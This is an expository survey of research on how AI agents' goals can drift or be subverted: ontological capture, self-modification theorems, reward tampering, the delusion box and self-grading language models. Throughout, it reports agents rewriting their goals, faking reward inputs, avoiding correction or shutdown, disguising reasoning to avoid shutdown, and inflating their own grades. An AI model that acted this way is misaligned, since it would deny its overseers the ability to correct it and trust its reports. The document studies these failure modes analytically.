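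The phrase "any number of neutrons" also settles a question that physics doesn't answer. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bond as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Whether a diamond made of it should count depends on what the machine, or its maker, wanted from diamonds. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people know that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to value a creature that has only some of them, and no further fact about brains will decide it for them. An agent that excludes carbon-14 isn't necessarily mistaken, and it has suffered capture only if its drive influenced the decision.

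### Would a drive pick the easiest translation?

The case for expecting capture in capable agents has three premises:

1. An agent that adopts a better world model has to translate its goal into the new model.
2. Several translations agree with everything the agent has counted as success so far.
3. The agent's drive gains most from the translation that is easiest to satisfy.

If all three hold, the drive will push a learning agent towards lenient concepts whenever its understanding improves, but each holds only in part.

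Most learning doesn't change the concepts that define a goal. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes an ontic shift, such as coming to believe that a dog called Fido exists, from an ontological shift, such as concluding that there are no dogs because the category is an illusion. Only the ontological shift threatens a goal about dogs. The essay also suggests that everyday concepts will be more stable than theoretical ones. For example, modern people have a very different physics from the ancient Greeks but much the same idea of a dog. A goal about kitchens might therefore not need to be translated into new concepts for a long time.

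A new way of representing the world can also be a trigger, even without new physics. *Ontology identification* predicts that an agent will discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of, and that already changes the terms in which the goal is defined.

When translation is necessary, its difficulty varies, and Pärnpuu uses ideas from the philosophy of science to distinguish the cases. Sometimes a bridge law links the two vocabularies, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, and the agent can follow that law. Sometimes one old concept corresponds to many new ones, as when different patterns of brain activity produce pain or different combinations of genes give blue eyes. An agent that knew of only one such combination wouldn't realise it had a problem. In the hardest cases, the old and new concepts have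 no logical relation. Newton and Einstein both used the word "mass", but Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, holds that its content changed completely between them. These cases leave a great deal of room for capture, whereas a bridge law leaves little.

A result about honesty supports the claim that past usage doesn't determine a translation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) studies how to train an AI to report what it believes, including about things its trainers cannot observe. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Such training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true, even if the evaluators never made a mistake during training. In one example, a weather-reporting AI learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed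 and now always shows no wind. Until the gauge jammed, the AI's reports could equally well have been about the wind or about what the gauge showed.

The theorem concerns answers to questions, but the same gap exists for goals. "Diamond" and "what passes the diamond test" pick out the same objects until someone makes a cheap crystal that passes the test without being diamond. The theorem rules out a guarantee of the right reading, but it doesn't show that the wrong one is likely.

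Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove something more encouraging. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. When can the first agent be sure that its variable is recoverable from the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses? The answer is that the variable must meet two conditions:

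- Mediation: once you know the variable, neither part of the world tells you anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Measuring any one chunk of the gas gives the temperature, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing about a distant one. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent is therefore at less risk than it seemed, because any new model that predicts the gas equally well and accounts for the link between its chunks must still contain the temperature in some form.

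The result tolerates small errors. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, then repeats the process. The two medians nearly always agree, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then shows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

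This is good evidence against the idea that any concept can translate into anything, but it doesn't rule out capture. Suitable variables don't always exist, and nobody has shown that "happiness" or "person" is one. The error bound is an average over what the agent expects to observe, so it allows large errors in rare cases, and an agent looking for easy success would seek those cases out. Finally, the theorem shows that the old concept can be recovered from the new model, but not that the agent's goal will attach to it.

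Examples alone may not be enough for an AI to learn a correct translation when that translation depends on human values. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the puzzle of an AI that uses a finite, narrow set of answers to objective questions to learn how to translate. If the examples deliberately left values out, it is hard to see where the AI would get information about them.

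The obvious objection to the idea that an agent will favor an easy translation of its goal is the argument for goal preservation, which a comment on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* applies to diamonds. An agent that would refuse a utility function yielding no diamonds should also refuse a translation of "diamond" that includes crystals that are easier to make.

This works as long as the agent can still use its old concept to judge the new one. The kitchen robot can, because its old list of ten surfaces scores the room at 0.4, while the short list scores it at 1. After a real ontological shift, the old concept may not apply to anything, in which case it ranks the sensible translation no higher than the lenient one. A series of small changes could have a similar effect, with each version approving the next by a standard that has already drifted slightly.

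The drive also needs a way to influence the choice, and Herd and colleagues suggest a plausible one. A mind with finite resources has to decide which lines of thought to pursue, and they assume that its motivation system also makes this decision, by assigning each line of thought a value. If a line of thought ends in "so the kitchen is already clean", the system expects a high score and may favour that line of thought as it would a rewarding action. This can happen without the agent planning to cheat. An agent that selected its concepts only by how well they predicted would not have this bias, and this property protects de Blanc's map.

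Where an agent's drive favors distorting its concepts, a more capable agent is likely to distort them more. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* distinguishes engineering failures, which are random, from adversarial ones, in which something searches for weaknesses. An agent with a detailed model of the world but a shallow model of its goal is in the adversary's position. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a possible result, in which an AI cares about keeping humans around but has its own alien conception of "humans", and happily replaces us with something that needs fewer resources. This is ontological capture if the AI once meant by "humans" what we mean and its drive distorted the concept, but a badly specified goal if the AI had the alien conception from the start.

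### Keeping the old concepts for evaluation

One reply is to let the agent predict the world with any concepts but require it to score outcomes with the ones it started with. The diamond machine would then use the concept of protons for nuclear engineering and the concept of type-6 atoms for counting diamonds. Changing its predictive concepts would no longer raise its score. This arrangement also restricts the agent less than locking its whole ontology, which *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests might seriously limit what an agent can learn.

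The difficulty is that the agent's old concepts still have to refer to something it can count. *Ontology identification* describes an extreme case in which an agent has unlimited computing power but can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Given evidence for quantum physics, it concludes that it lives in an atomic universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer, and we can't predict what it would do to our universe as a result.

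An agent that freezes only its evaluation can believe in nuclei, but it acts like an agent that can't. According to the article, giving a universe no probability leads to the same behaviour as giving every outcome in it the same utility. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of nuclear physics. A nuclear universe contains no type-6 atoms, so under the frozen goal every action there scores zero. The agent's decision then depends only on the remaining 0.1 per cent, the probability it gives to the giant computer, and it acts as though our universe didn't matter.

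To avoid this, the agent needs a rule for translating its old atoms into the new model. Freezing the concepts has therefore moved the problem into the translation. That is still some progress, because a designer can put conditions on the translation. One condition would let the agent adopt a new translation only if it matches the old concepts wherever they still apply. This would stop the kitchen robot from shrinking its list, but it wouldn't help with carbon-14, because the old concept doesn't settle how to classify it.

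The agent could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but "programmer" is itself one of the old concepts. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent that expects programmers made of carbon atoms and can find only quantum fields. A drive could bias the agent toward a lenient answer about who counts as a programmer just as easily as about what counts as a diamond.

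## When a self-modifying agent would rewrite its own goal

An agent that can distort the translation of its goal can perhaps also replace the goal outright. Everitt and colleagues set concepts aside and ask when an agent would replace its goal if nothing stopped it. This depends on how the agent evaluates its plans. If it judges the future by the goal it will have at that time, it wants an easier goal. If it judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour, it rejects the easier goal. If it uses its present goal but doesn't foresee this effect, it is indifferent to the change and may rewrite itself by accident.

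### Actions that also pick the next goal

In the ordinary agent loop, an action affects only the world. In the self-modification model, every action has two parts:

action = (what the agent does in the world, the utility function it will use next)

In the first version of the model, an action also picks the agent's next utility function. A kitchen robot might wipe a counter and keep its goal, or wipe the counter and replace its goal with a utility function that always returns 1. In a second version, the action picks the next policy instead.

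Letting an agent edit its goal allows much the same changes as letting it edit its policy. A new goal brings a new policy with it, because the later agent acts on the new goal. Conversely, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. A robot that could edit only its goal could therefore still give itself any policy.

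Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers in their model. The agent can make any modification at any step and knows exactly which goal or policy it is installing. If an agent with this much freedom leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer opportunities should too. They measure performance by the total score that the agent's original utility function gives to what actually happens, and they assume that this function captures what the designer wanted.

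### Three ways to value an action

Suppose an agent takes an action and receives a percept, and call the resulting history h. Let u-now be the utility function the agent has when it chooses, and u-next the one its action installs. The three kinds of agent value the action like this:

| Agent | Value of an action |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | expected [ u-next(h) + γ × value of continuing with the present policy ] |
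| Ignorant | expected [ u-now(h) + γ × value of continuing with the present policy ] |
| Realistic | expected [ u-now(h) + γ × value of continuing with the next policy ] |

The agent calculates the value of continuing by applying the same formula to each later step in turn. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the scoring function it has by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents score every step with the function they have now. The ignorant agent expects to keep choosing as it does today, but the realistic agent expects the policy it installs to make the later choices.

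The chess agent with the buggy text interface shows what these differences amount to. Once it has typed the command that gives it full marks for everything, it has no reason to play well. Some invented numbers help here. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose that honest play earns 0.6 a step and careless play 0.1. A steady score of s per step is then worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s. Ignoring the step in which the agent types the command, the comparison looks like this:

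| Agent | Value of rewriting | Value of playing on | Choice | What the original goal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Rewrites | 1 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 1 or 6 |
| Realistic | 1 | 6 | Refuses | 6 |

The hedonistic agent scores the future after a rewrite with the new utility function, which gives it the maximum score. The ignorant agent still cares about chess, but it expects to keep trying to win after the rewrite, so it sees no loss in the change. The realistic agent predicts that the rewrite would make it play carelessly, and it judges that play by its current goal, so it counts the rewrite as a loss.

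Better foresight would not stop the hedonistic agent from rewriting its goal. Even if it correctly predicted that it would start losing nearly every game, it would value the rewrite at 10, because the new function gives lost games the maximum score too. Everitt and colleagues confirm that their result also holds for hedonistic agents that forecast accurately.

### The three theorems

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. It holds that always installing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, whatever has happened so far. The proof is short. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than

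1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and this policy is worth exactly that much. What the agent does in the world makes no difference to the sum, so it may do anything. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to go on collecting its score, and is hard to stop. It might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues don't work out which outcome to expect when.

The other two theorems need an assumption called modification-independence. It applies to two histories that have the same moves and percepts and differ only in that the agent rewrote itself during one of them. The agent's utility function must give both histories the same score, and its belief must give the same predictions after both. The utility function therefore can't penalize self-modification itself, so the agent has to avoid bad modifications because of their consequences.

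Under this assumption, Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two policies differ only in the modification they make at one step, the agent predicts the same moves and percepts after either one and scores them with the same function. It therefore values the policies equally and has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful modification. A robot of this kind might drive through a puddle to save time, because its plans take no account of how a short circuit would affect its later choices. A robot whose world model includes short circuits is still ignorant in the relevant sense if the formula it uses to value actions leaves them out.

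Theorem 16 is the reassuring result. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later changes into will also choose optimal actions by the standard of the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the policy in use now chooses the best possible action. That action includes the choice of the next policy.
2. Suppose the next policy would do worse than the original one after some percept. The agent gives every percept at least a small probability, so this lowers the expected value of the action.
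3. Making the same move in the world while installing the original policy would then have been worth more, so the action wasn't the best one after all.
4. The next policy must therefore also choose the best action, and the argument starts again from there.

Realistic agents do well by their original goal almost by definition, as Everitt and colleagues admit, because these agents value actions by their expected score under that goal. The theorem also shows that the agent keeps making good choices through any number of rewrites. It still allows harmless changes, such as code that runs faster and plays the same moves. It covers only the situations the agent actually gets into, so a later policy might play terribly in a position that earlier versions would never have reached.

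Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a similar, earlier theorem that an agent will not modify itself if it changes policy only for a strict gain. Hibbard defends the condition by asking why an agent would go to the trouble for no improvement. But the result depends heavily on this condition. Under it, even the ignorant chess agent would leave itself alone, because both its options score 6. Theorem 16 does not need the condition, so a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties. This is a better guarantee for a designer who can't be sure how the agent will break them.

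### When modification-independence fails

The later paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls realistic agents "TI-considering" (for "time-inconsistency") and splits modification-independence into three assumptions. If any of them fails, even a realistic agent can have a reason to change its goal.

One assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it has no direct effect on the world. This assumption fails if others can read the agent's code. Suppose a chess opponent will offer a valuable draw only to an agent that has verifiably stopped caring about winning. The realistic agent may then rewrite its goal because doing so serves its present goal, much as a negotiator might give up the right to back out.

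Another assumption is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. If the owner's reaction to a change in the function would reveal something useful, the agent has a reason to make the change and observe the reaction. The remaining assumption is that the reward function scores states of the world, not reward functions. Omohundro's odd example of a system rewarded for storing a zero function violates this assumption.

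The theorem is still useful despite these three exceptions. In each, the agent judges the change by its present goal, so it won't switch to an easy goal merely because it would score highly on it. But the designer can no longer assume that the goal will stay the same, and the privacy assumption in particular seems unlikely to hold for software that its developers inspect.

### Does rationality require the realistic formula?

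Theorem 16 applies to an agent that judges the future by its present goal. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to judge it this way. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it doesn't. On their account, instrumental rationality forbids an agent from failing to take a required means to a goal it has. An agent that drops a goal never does this, because it hasn't yet failed to take the means before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

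A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the argument responds with a slightly simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and can see that keeping the goal is a means to getting one.

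The critic's reply is persuasive if having a goal on Monday includes caring whether it is achieved on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues can deny that it does, since they allow for goals much thinner than human desires. Another participant in the discussion said that an agent can score all future states by its present goal and add up the scores, or it can score each state by the goal it has at that moment and add those up. An agent that maximises the second sum is the hedonistic agent of Theorem 14, and it would want to change at once to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. One of the paper's authors replied that they claim only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, not that any agent will do it.

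Neither side's argument affects the theorems, which take the formula as given. But the dispute matters to anyone who hopes intelligence alone will protect a goal. If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent can be hedonistic, or indifferent to losing its goal, without making any reasoning mistake that more intelligence would correct, so the designer has to supply the realistic formula.

### Small errors that grow

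Theorem 16 also needs an agent that always picks the very best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent can fall short of the best value by some small amount ε. Without self-modification, such an agent chooses afresh at every step, so it is never more than ε short of what it could still get. With self-modification, it chooses its later policy in advance, when discounting makes later losses look small. A loss that begins t − 1 steps from now can be as large as

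ε / γ^(t − 1)

before it costs more than ε today. The only other limit is 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can lose.

In the chess example, switching from honest to careless play immediately lowers the agent's total discounted score by 5. Suppose the agent tolerates an error of 0.1. If it switches 38 steps from now, the loss as valued today is 5 × 0.9³⁸, or about 0.09, which is within the tolerance. The agent could therefore adopt a policy today that plays honestly for 38 steps and carelessly after that. Heavier discounting allows an earlier switch. With a discount factor of 0.8 and the same scores per step, the agent could switch after 15 steps.

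Setting ε to zero recovers Theorem 16 with a simpler proof than the original, because an agent that tolerates no loss now can't have planned to incur one later.

Tětek and colleagues find that mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect choice. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a step. With γ = 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, and the ability to modify itself doesn't make this worse over time. If instead the probabilities it assigns to events are wrong by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. Such an agent keeps acting on nearly correct knowledge and sees no benefit in changing itself for the worse.

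These figures are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that a typical imperfect agent will decay like this. An owner who really cares about the discounted total loses no more than 0.1 in the chess example. But designers often discount only because planning far ahead is too hard, and they would still mind if the robot stopped working properly after 38 steps. So Theorem 16 gives no long-run guarantee for real machines, which are at best close to rational.

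### What a realistic agent may still do

A realistic agent can refuse to rewrite its goal and still tamper with its inputs. The chess agent's original utility function returns the last reward received. If the agent can make the chessboard program report a win at every step, its current utility function assigns that future a value of 10, compared with 6 for honest play. The agent would therefore reject the command that changes its goal and fake the results instead. The realistic formula preserves the agent's original utility function, which in this case depends on the reported results rather than the games themselves.

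Theorem 16 also doesn't cover ontological capture, because its formal model leaves out concepts and doesn't let actions replace the agent's belief. *Model-based Utility Functions* explains why an agent can't treat its beliefs as it treats its goals. To judge a new predictive model by looking ahead, the agent would have to use forecasts from its old model, which would naturally favour the old model. It has to compare how well the two models fit its history instead. The agent therefore changes its world model through a separate process that Theorem 16 doesn't cover, and if its goal is stated in that model's terms, the goal's meaning can change with the model.

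It is also generous to assume that the agent knows exactly what its own modifications do. The effect of "return 1" is obvious, but it is much harder to see that a faster image program also makes the kitchen robot slightly worse at detecting grease. If the robot expects the update to raise its score from 6 to 6.1, it will install it, even if the score would actually fall to 1. The limits that Tětek and colleagues derive for mistaken predictions don't apply here, because their agents also know exactly which policy they are installing. Everitt and colleagues call perfect knowledge of self-modifications an important assumption to relax.

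### Resisting correction

The protection that Theorem 16 offers also works against designers who gave the agent the wrong goal. A realistic agent will use its current goal to judge the corrected one, and will try to keep the current goal.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid world of rocks and diamonds where the reward function gives reward for rocks until the user corrects it. A realistic agent avoids both the user and the tampering squares, and spends its time gathering rocks. An agent that ignores how a changed reward function would affect its later choices doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds as intended.

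This second agent closely resembles the ignorant agent in Theorem 15, so the ignorance that lets an agent damage its own goal also lets its owner repair it. The paper concludes that a designer must choose between protecting the reward function from accidents and letting the user change it. Sometimes the learning algorithm may determine this before anyone has considered it. SARSA and Q-learning are two standard methods for model-free learning. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and some variants seem to be naturally realistic. Q-learning learns from the best available action, whether or not the agent will take it, and may naturally ignore the change.

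The obvious fix is to give the agent an incentive to accept correction, but the right incentive is difficult to design. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent crossing a grid to a target. On the way it must pass a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent makes a detour to press the button, and if they reward acceptance, it stays near the tile to trigger requests.

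Hudson's proposal lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to take a detour to avoid one. The agent's reward for each action is its own prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal if it refused the update, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent doesn't look beyond this reward. Walking straight to the target and accepting a shutdown therefore earns the most reward.

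Hudson proves that the method works without loss of performance for any goal that doesn't include its own survival, provided that the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. The method also worked in grid worlds. When given to language models as an instruction in the prompt, it sharply reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a shutdown. However, the agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates if blocking them has no downside for it, so disrupting the update channel must have at least a slight downside.

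A realistic agent may also stop learning. Suppose the kitchen robot's utility function changes as it finds out what its owner likes, and it currently believes the owner wants shiny counters above all. By that standard, learning more can only distract it from shining counters, so it has a reason to switch off its learning. This applies if the robot treats its current guess as its goal, but not if its goal is to serve the owner's tastes, whatever they turn out to be.

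A self-modifying agent may also remove the part of its program that makes it explore, because trying unpromising actions usually lowers its expected score. It may then never discover that its world model is wrong.

An agent that doesn't resist correction may still become unable to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses a conflict that Wang and colleagues identified between improving performance now and staying able to learn later. An agent might enlarge or reshape its learning system so freely that it can no longer generalise from a limited number of corrections. A kitchen robot with this problem would learn not to put the blue cup in the oven, but would still put the red one there.

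### Can the agent afford to check?

To use the realistic formula, an agent has to predict the result of each modification and score it with its present goal. Herd and colleagues, who call goal rewriting "motivation hacking", agree that this would prevent such rewriting in principle. They doubt that an agent could do this all the time, because model-based prediction takes vastly more computing than a model-free estimate of what tends to bring reward. People seem to use model-based prediction for only some of their decisions.

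One illustration of the danger of wireheading is an implant that makes every moment ecstatic but switches off long enough for its owner to eat and attend to other needs. Someone who considers how the implant would affect her present goals turns it down, because she would stop pursuing them. But people can also value an abstract idea such as "a new source of pleasure", since new pleasures have been rewarding before. Someone who does may be drawn to the implant by her present motivation, without working out what it would do to her life.

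The problem is worse for thoughts than for actions, because an agent has to select among far more of them. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise: the agent uses the less demanding method to choose its lines of thought and the more demanding one to check its actions, including any change to its motivation. This seems a sensible defence against goal rewriting, but it is weaker against ontological capture, because the agent can redraw a concept within a line of thought that never reaches the more demanding check. Herd and colleagues conclude that preventing motivation hacking looks possible in principle but may be prohibitively difficult in practice.

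### Can any procedure judge a modification?

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can work out what a modification is worth. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any procedure that always finishes could do so. They call such a procedure a gate. It takes the current program and a proposed replacement, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. An ideal gate would be sound, meaning it never accepts a replacement that isn't better, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that is.

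They prove that no gate can be both for all programs. Let a program score 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and score 0 otherwise. The present program outputs 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on itself:

- If the gate accepts the replacement, it outputs 0. It is no better than the present program, so the gate isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects the replacement, it outputs 1. It is better, so the gate isn't complete.

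A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't solve the problem, because a deterministic program could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome replacement harder to write, but that replacement still exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concludes that, under broad conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. The paper adds that this doesn't make such systems unsafe.

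A gate can still have one of the two properties. Rejecting every change is sound but useless. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does better by accepting a rewrite only with a proof that it helps, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. For cases where no proof is available, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests instead and limits the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. For example, a total risk of 5 per cent could be divided into 2.5 per cent for the first change, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on. This requires more testing and misses more improvements.

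The impossibility proof relies on a contrived program and unlimited running time. If the gate tests a finite number of proposals and gives each a fixed time limit, it can try them all. The contrived program then fails because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit allows. Practical systems already work roughly like this, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than it first appears.

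But the guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises this measured score while lowering the true one. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to finish any of them in time, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update speeds up one task but makes the program fail another. The measured score rises every time, so the gate accepts every update. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its true score has fallen to 5. The agent hasn't rewritten its goal or tried to fool the gate. Periodically retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

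The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because a human isn't a procedure of this kind. Moser and colleagues leave open how much human review would help. The agent would at least have to submit its changes for review, and a realistic agent with the wrong goal has a reason to avoid that.

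## Pleasure: agents that seek their own reward

If an agent's goal is to receive reward, judging every change by that goal gives it no reason to avoid tampering, as with the chess agent that fakes its results. A drive for pleasure gives an agent this goal, even if the agent feels nothing.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put a programmable filter, the delusion box, between an agent and the world. The world produces an observation, the box passes it through a function d, and the agent receives the result:

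what the agent observes = d(what the world produces)

At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes the program for d. At first, d leaves everything unchanged. The rest of the world can't read the program, so it can't punish the agent for what it writes.

The agents in the paper are modeled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its history and gives simpler worlds more weight, which no real computer could do. It has to discover the box by exploring.

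Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the box exists, the agent can program it to return 1 at every step, so trying to use it is worth at least P. Ring and Orseau then make the alternative look as good as possible. They suppose that an agent that ignores the box gets r if the box exists and a perfect 1 if it doesn't:

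value of ignoring the box = P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent prefers the box once P exceeds this value, which happens when

P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At P = 0.8, the box is worth 0.8 and ignoring it is worth 0.6. An agent that already earns 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure, so a well-rewarded agent needs more certainty before it chooses the box.

The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will try the box, and a more realistic agent would try it much sooner. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box reduces its reward by only 0.05. Trying the box is then worthwhile once P exceeds 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent.

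Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine's demand for proof wouldn't prevent this, because the box does raise a reward-seeking agent's expected utility. They compare such an agent to a drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to learn about the world, which it may need to survive and go on collecting reward. Reward is only part of what the agent observes, so it can fake the reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

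Removing the reward signal does not solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent with a goal, such as reaching a certain place, that recognises success only by what it observes. Its utility halves with every step it takes. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and actually reaching it takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/2⁷, which is less than 1 per cent. Unlike the reward-seeking agent, it must replace its view of the world to use the box. An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box. Of the four kinds they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use it constantly.

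A few years later, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presented a browser program that runs simplified variants of AIXI in small mazes. The agent normally searches for a tile that dispenses reward. In the wireheading demonstration, the maze also has a tile that lets the agent alter its sensors so that every percept carries a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent searches for the dispenser until this other tile comes within its planning range of six steps, then heads straight for it. After that, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

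This illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because Aslanides built the agent to maximise expected reward and then put the largest possible reward within its reach. It does show that the argument applies even to agents with little intelligence, since this one looked only six steps ahead.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting prove a similar result for any agent that gets its reward from observations. Suppose a tampering action is available in every state and always brings an expected reward of 1, the maximum. Suppose also that honest work never brings more than some limit below 1. Then the best policy is to always tamper.

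The proof compares tampering now with working honestly for one step first. Tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible value. An agent that works honestly for one step gets at most the honest limit for that step, plus γ times that maximum. With γ = 0.9 and an honest limit of 0.6, tampering is worth 10, while working honestly first is worth at most 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. The agent therefore loses at least 0.4 by working honestly for one step, however long its horizon.

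The assumption that tampering always pays in full does most of the work in this lemma. A language model that sets its own reward meets the assumption exactly, because it can give itself full marks for anything. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to see whether they would learn to do so. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under each of three conditions:

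| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | None possible |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, "accuracy" means overlap with a reference summary, which is a harsh measure. When Llama's reward came from an external score, its reward and accuracy on summaries were both about 0.20. When it set its own reward, its reward was about 0.95 and its accuracy was about 0.05.

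The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is the best part of the design. Both conditions use the same prompt and ask for the same grade, but the grade determines the reward only in Selfgrade. Overconfidence alone accounts for the 0.55 in Honest, since nothing in that condition teaches the model to grade accurately. Control over the reward adds about 0.37 more. Without the Honest condition, readers could easily attribute the whole 0.92 to wireheading.

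Inflation under Selfgrade also depended on the task, and was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward to add together. But correct answers earned nothing extra under Selfgrade, so a simpler explanation is that 500 rounds of training didn't destroy a skill the model already had.

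The experiment tested only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of the simplest forms of tampering, writing a high number. A larger model might not tamper, or might do so less obviously. It might also inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if it infers that good grades could influence whether people deploy it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) examines a subtler kind of self-assessment. A model earns reward when an evaluator answers questions about its work favourably. When the model was its own evaluator, its reasoning accuracy improved at first. After training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while reward kept rising, and the model's reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task. Including correct answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented this collapse.

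Zhou (2026) explains in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* why a model judges its own answers poorly. A judge that sees a proposed answer without a reference tends to score it on how plausible it looks, so training produces answers that are plausible but wrong. These answers also fooled models from other families with up to 14 billion parameters, and a panel of three families accepted 55 per cent of them even though all three had to agree. The judge still accepted about 72 per cent of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but about 1 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer first.

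This is closer to ordinary reward hacking than to wireheading, but it suggests that self-grading is dangerous even when the model can't write its own score directly.

### Pleasures that run out

Real pleasures usually fade as the need behind them is satisfied. Nearly all of Metoyer's agents that could reset their own needs failed to learn the task, even though their appetites were limited in this way. A designer might hope that such a limit would give an agent less reason to tamper, since nothing it does can bring unlimited reward.

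In one comparison, 11 of 20 training runs succeeded with the task reward alone. Adding needs that the agent could reset was supposed to help, but only 1 of 20 runs succeeded with them. When each reset reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, every run succeeded, but with a reduction of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. Evidently, a limit on total pleasure doesn't make a drive safe if the agent can satisfy it too easily while it is still learning.

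### Does training by reward create a wish for reward?

The delusion-box argument assumes an agent that wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that training with reward needn't produce such an agent. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and these may not have been aimed at getting reward.

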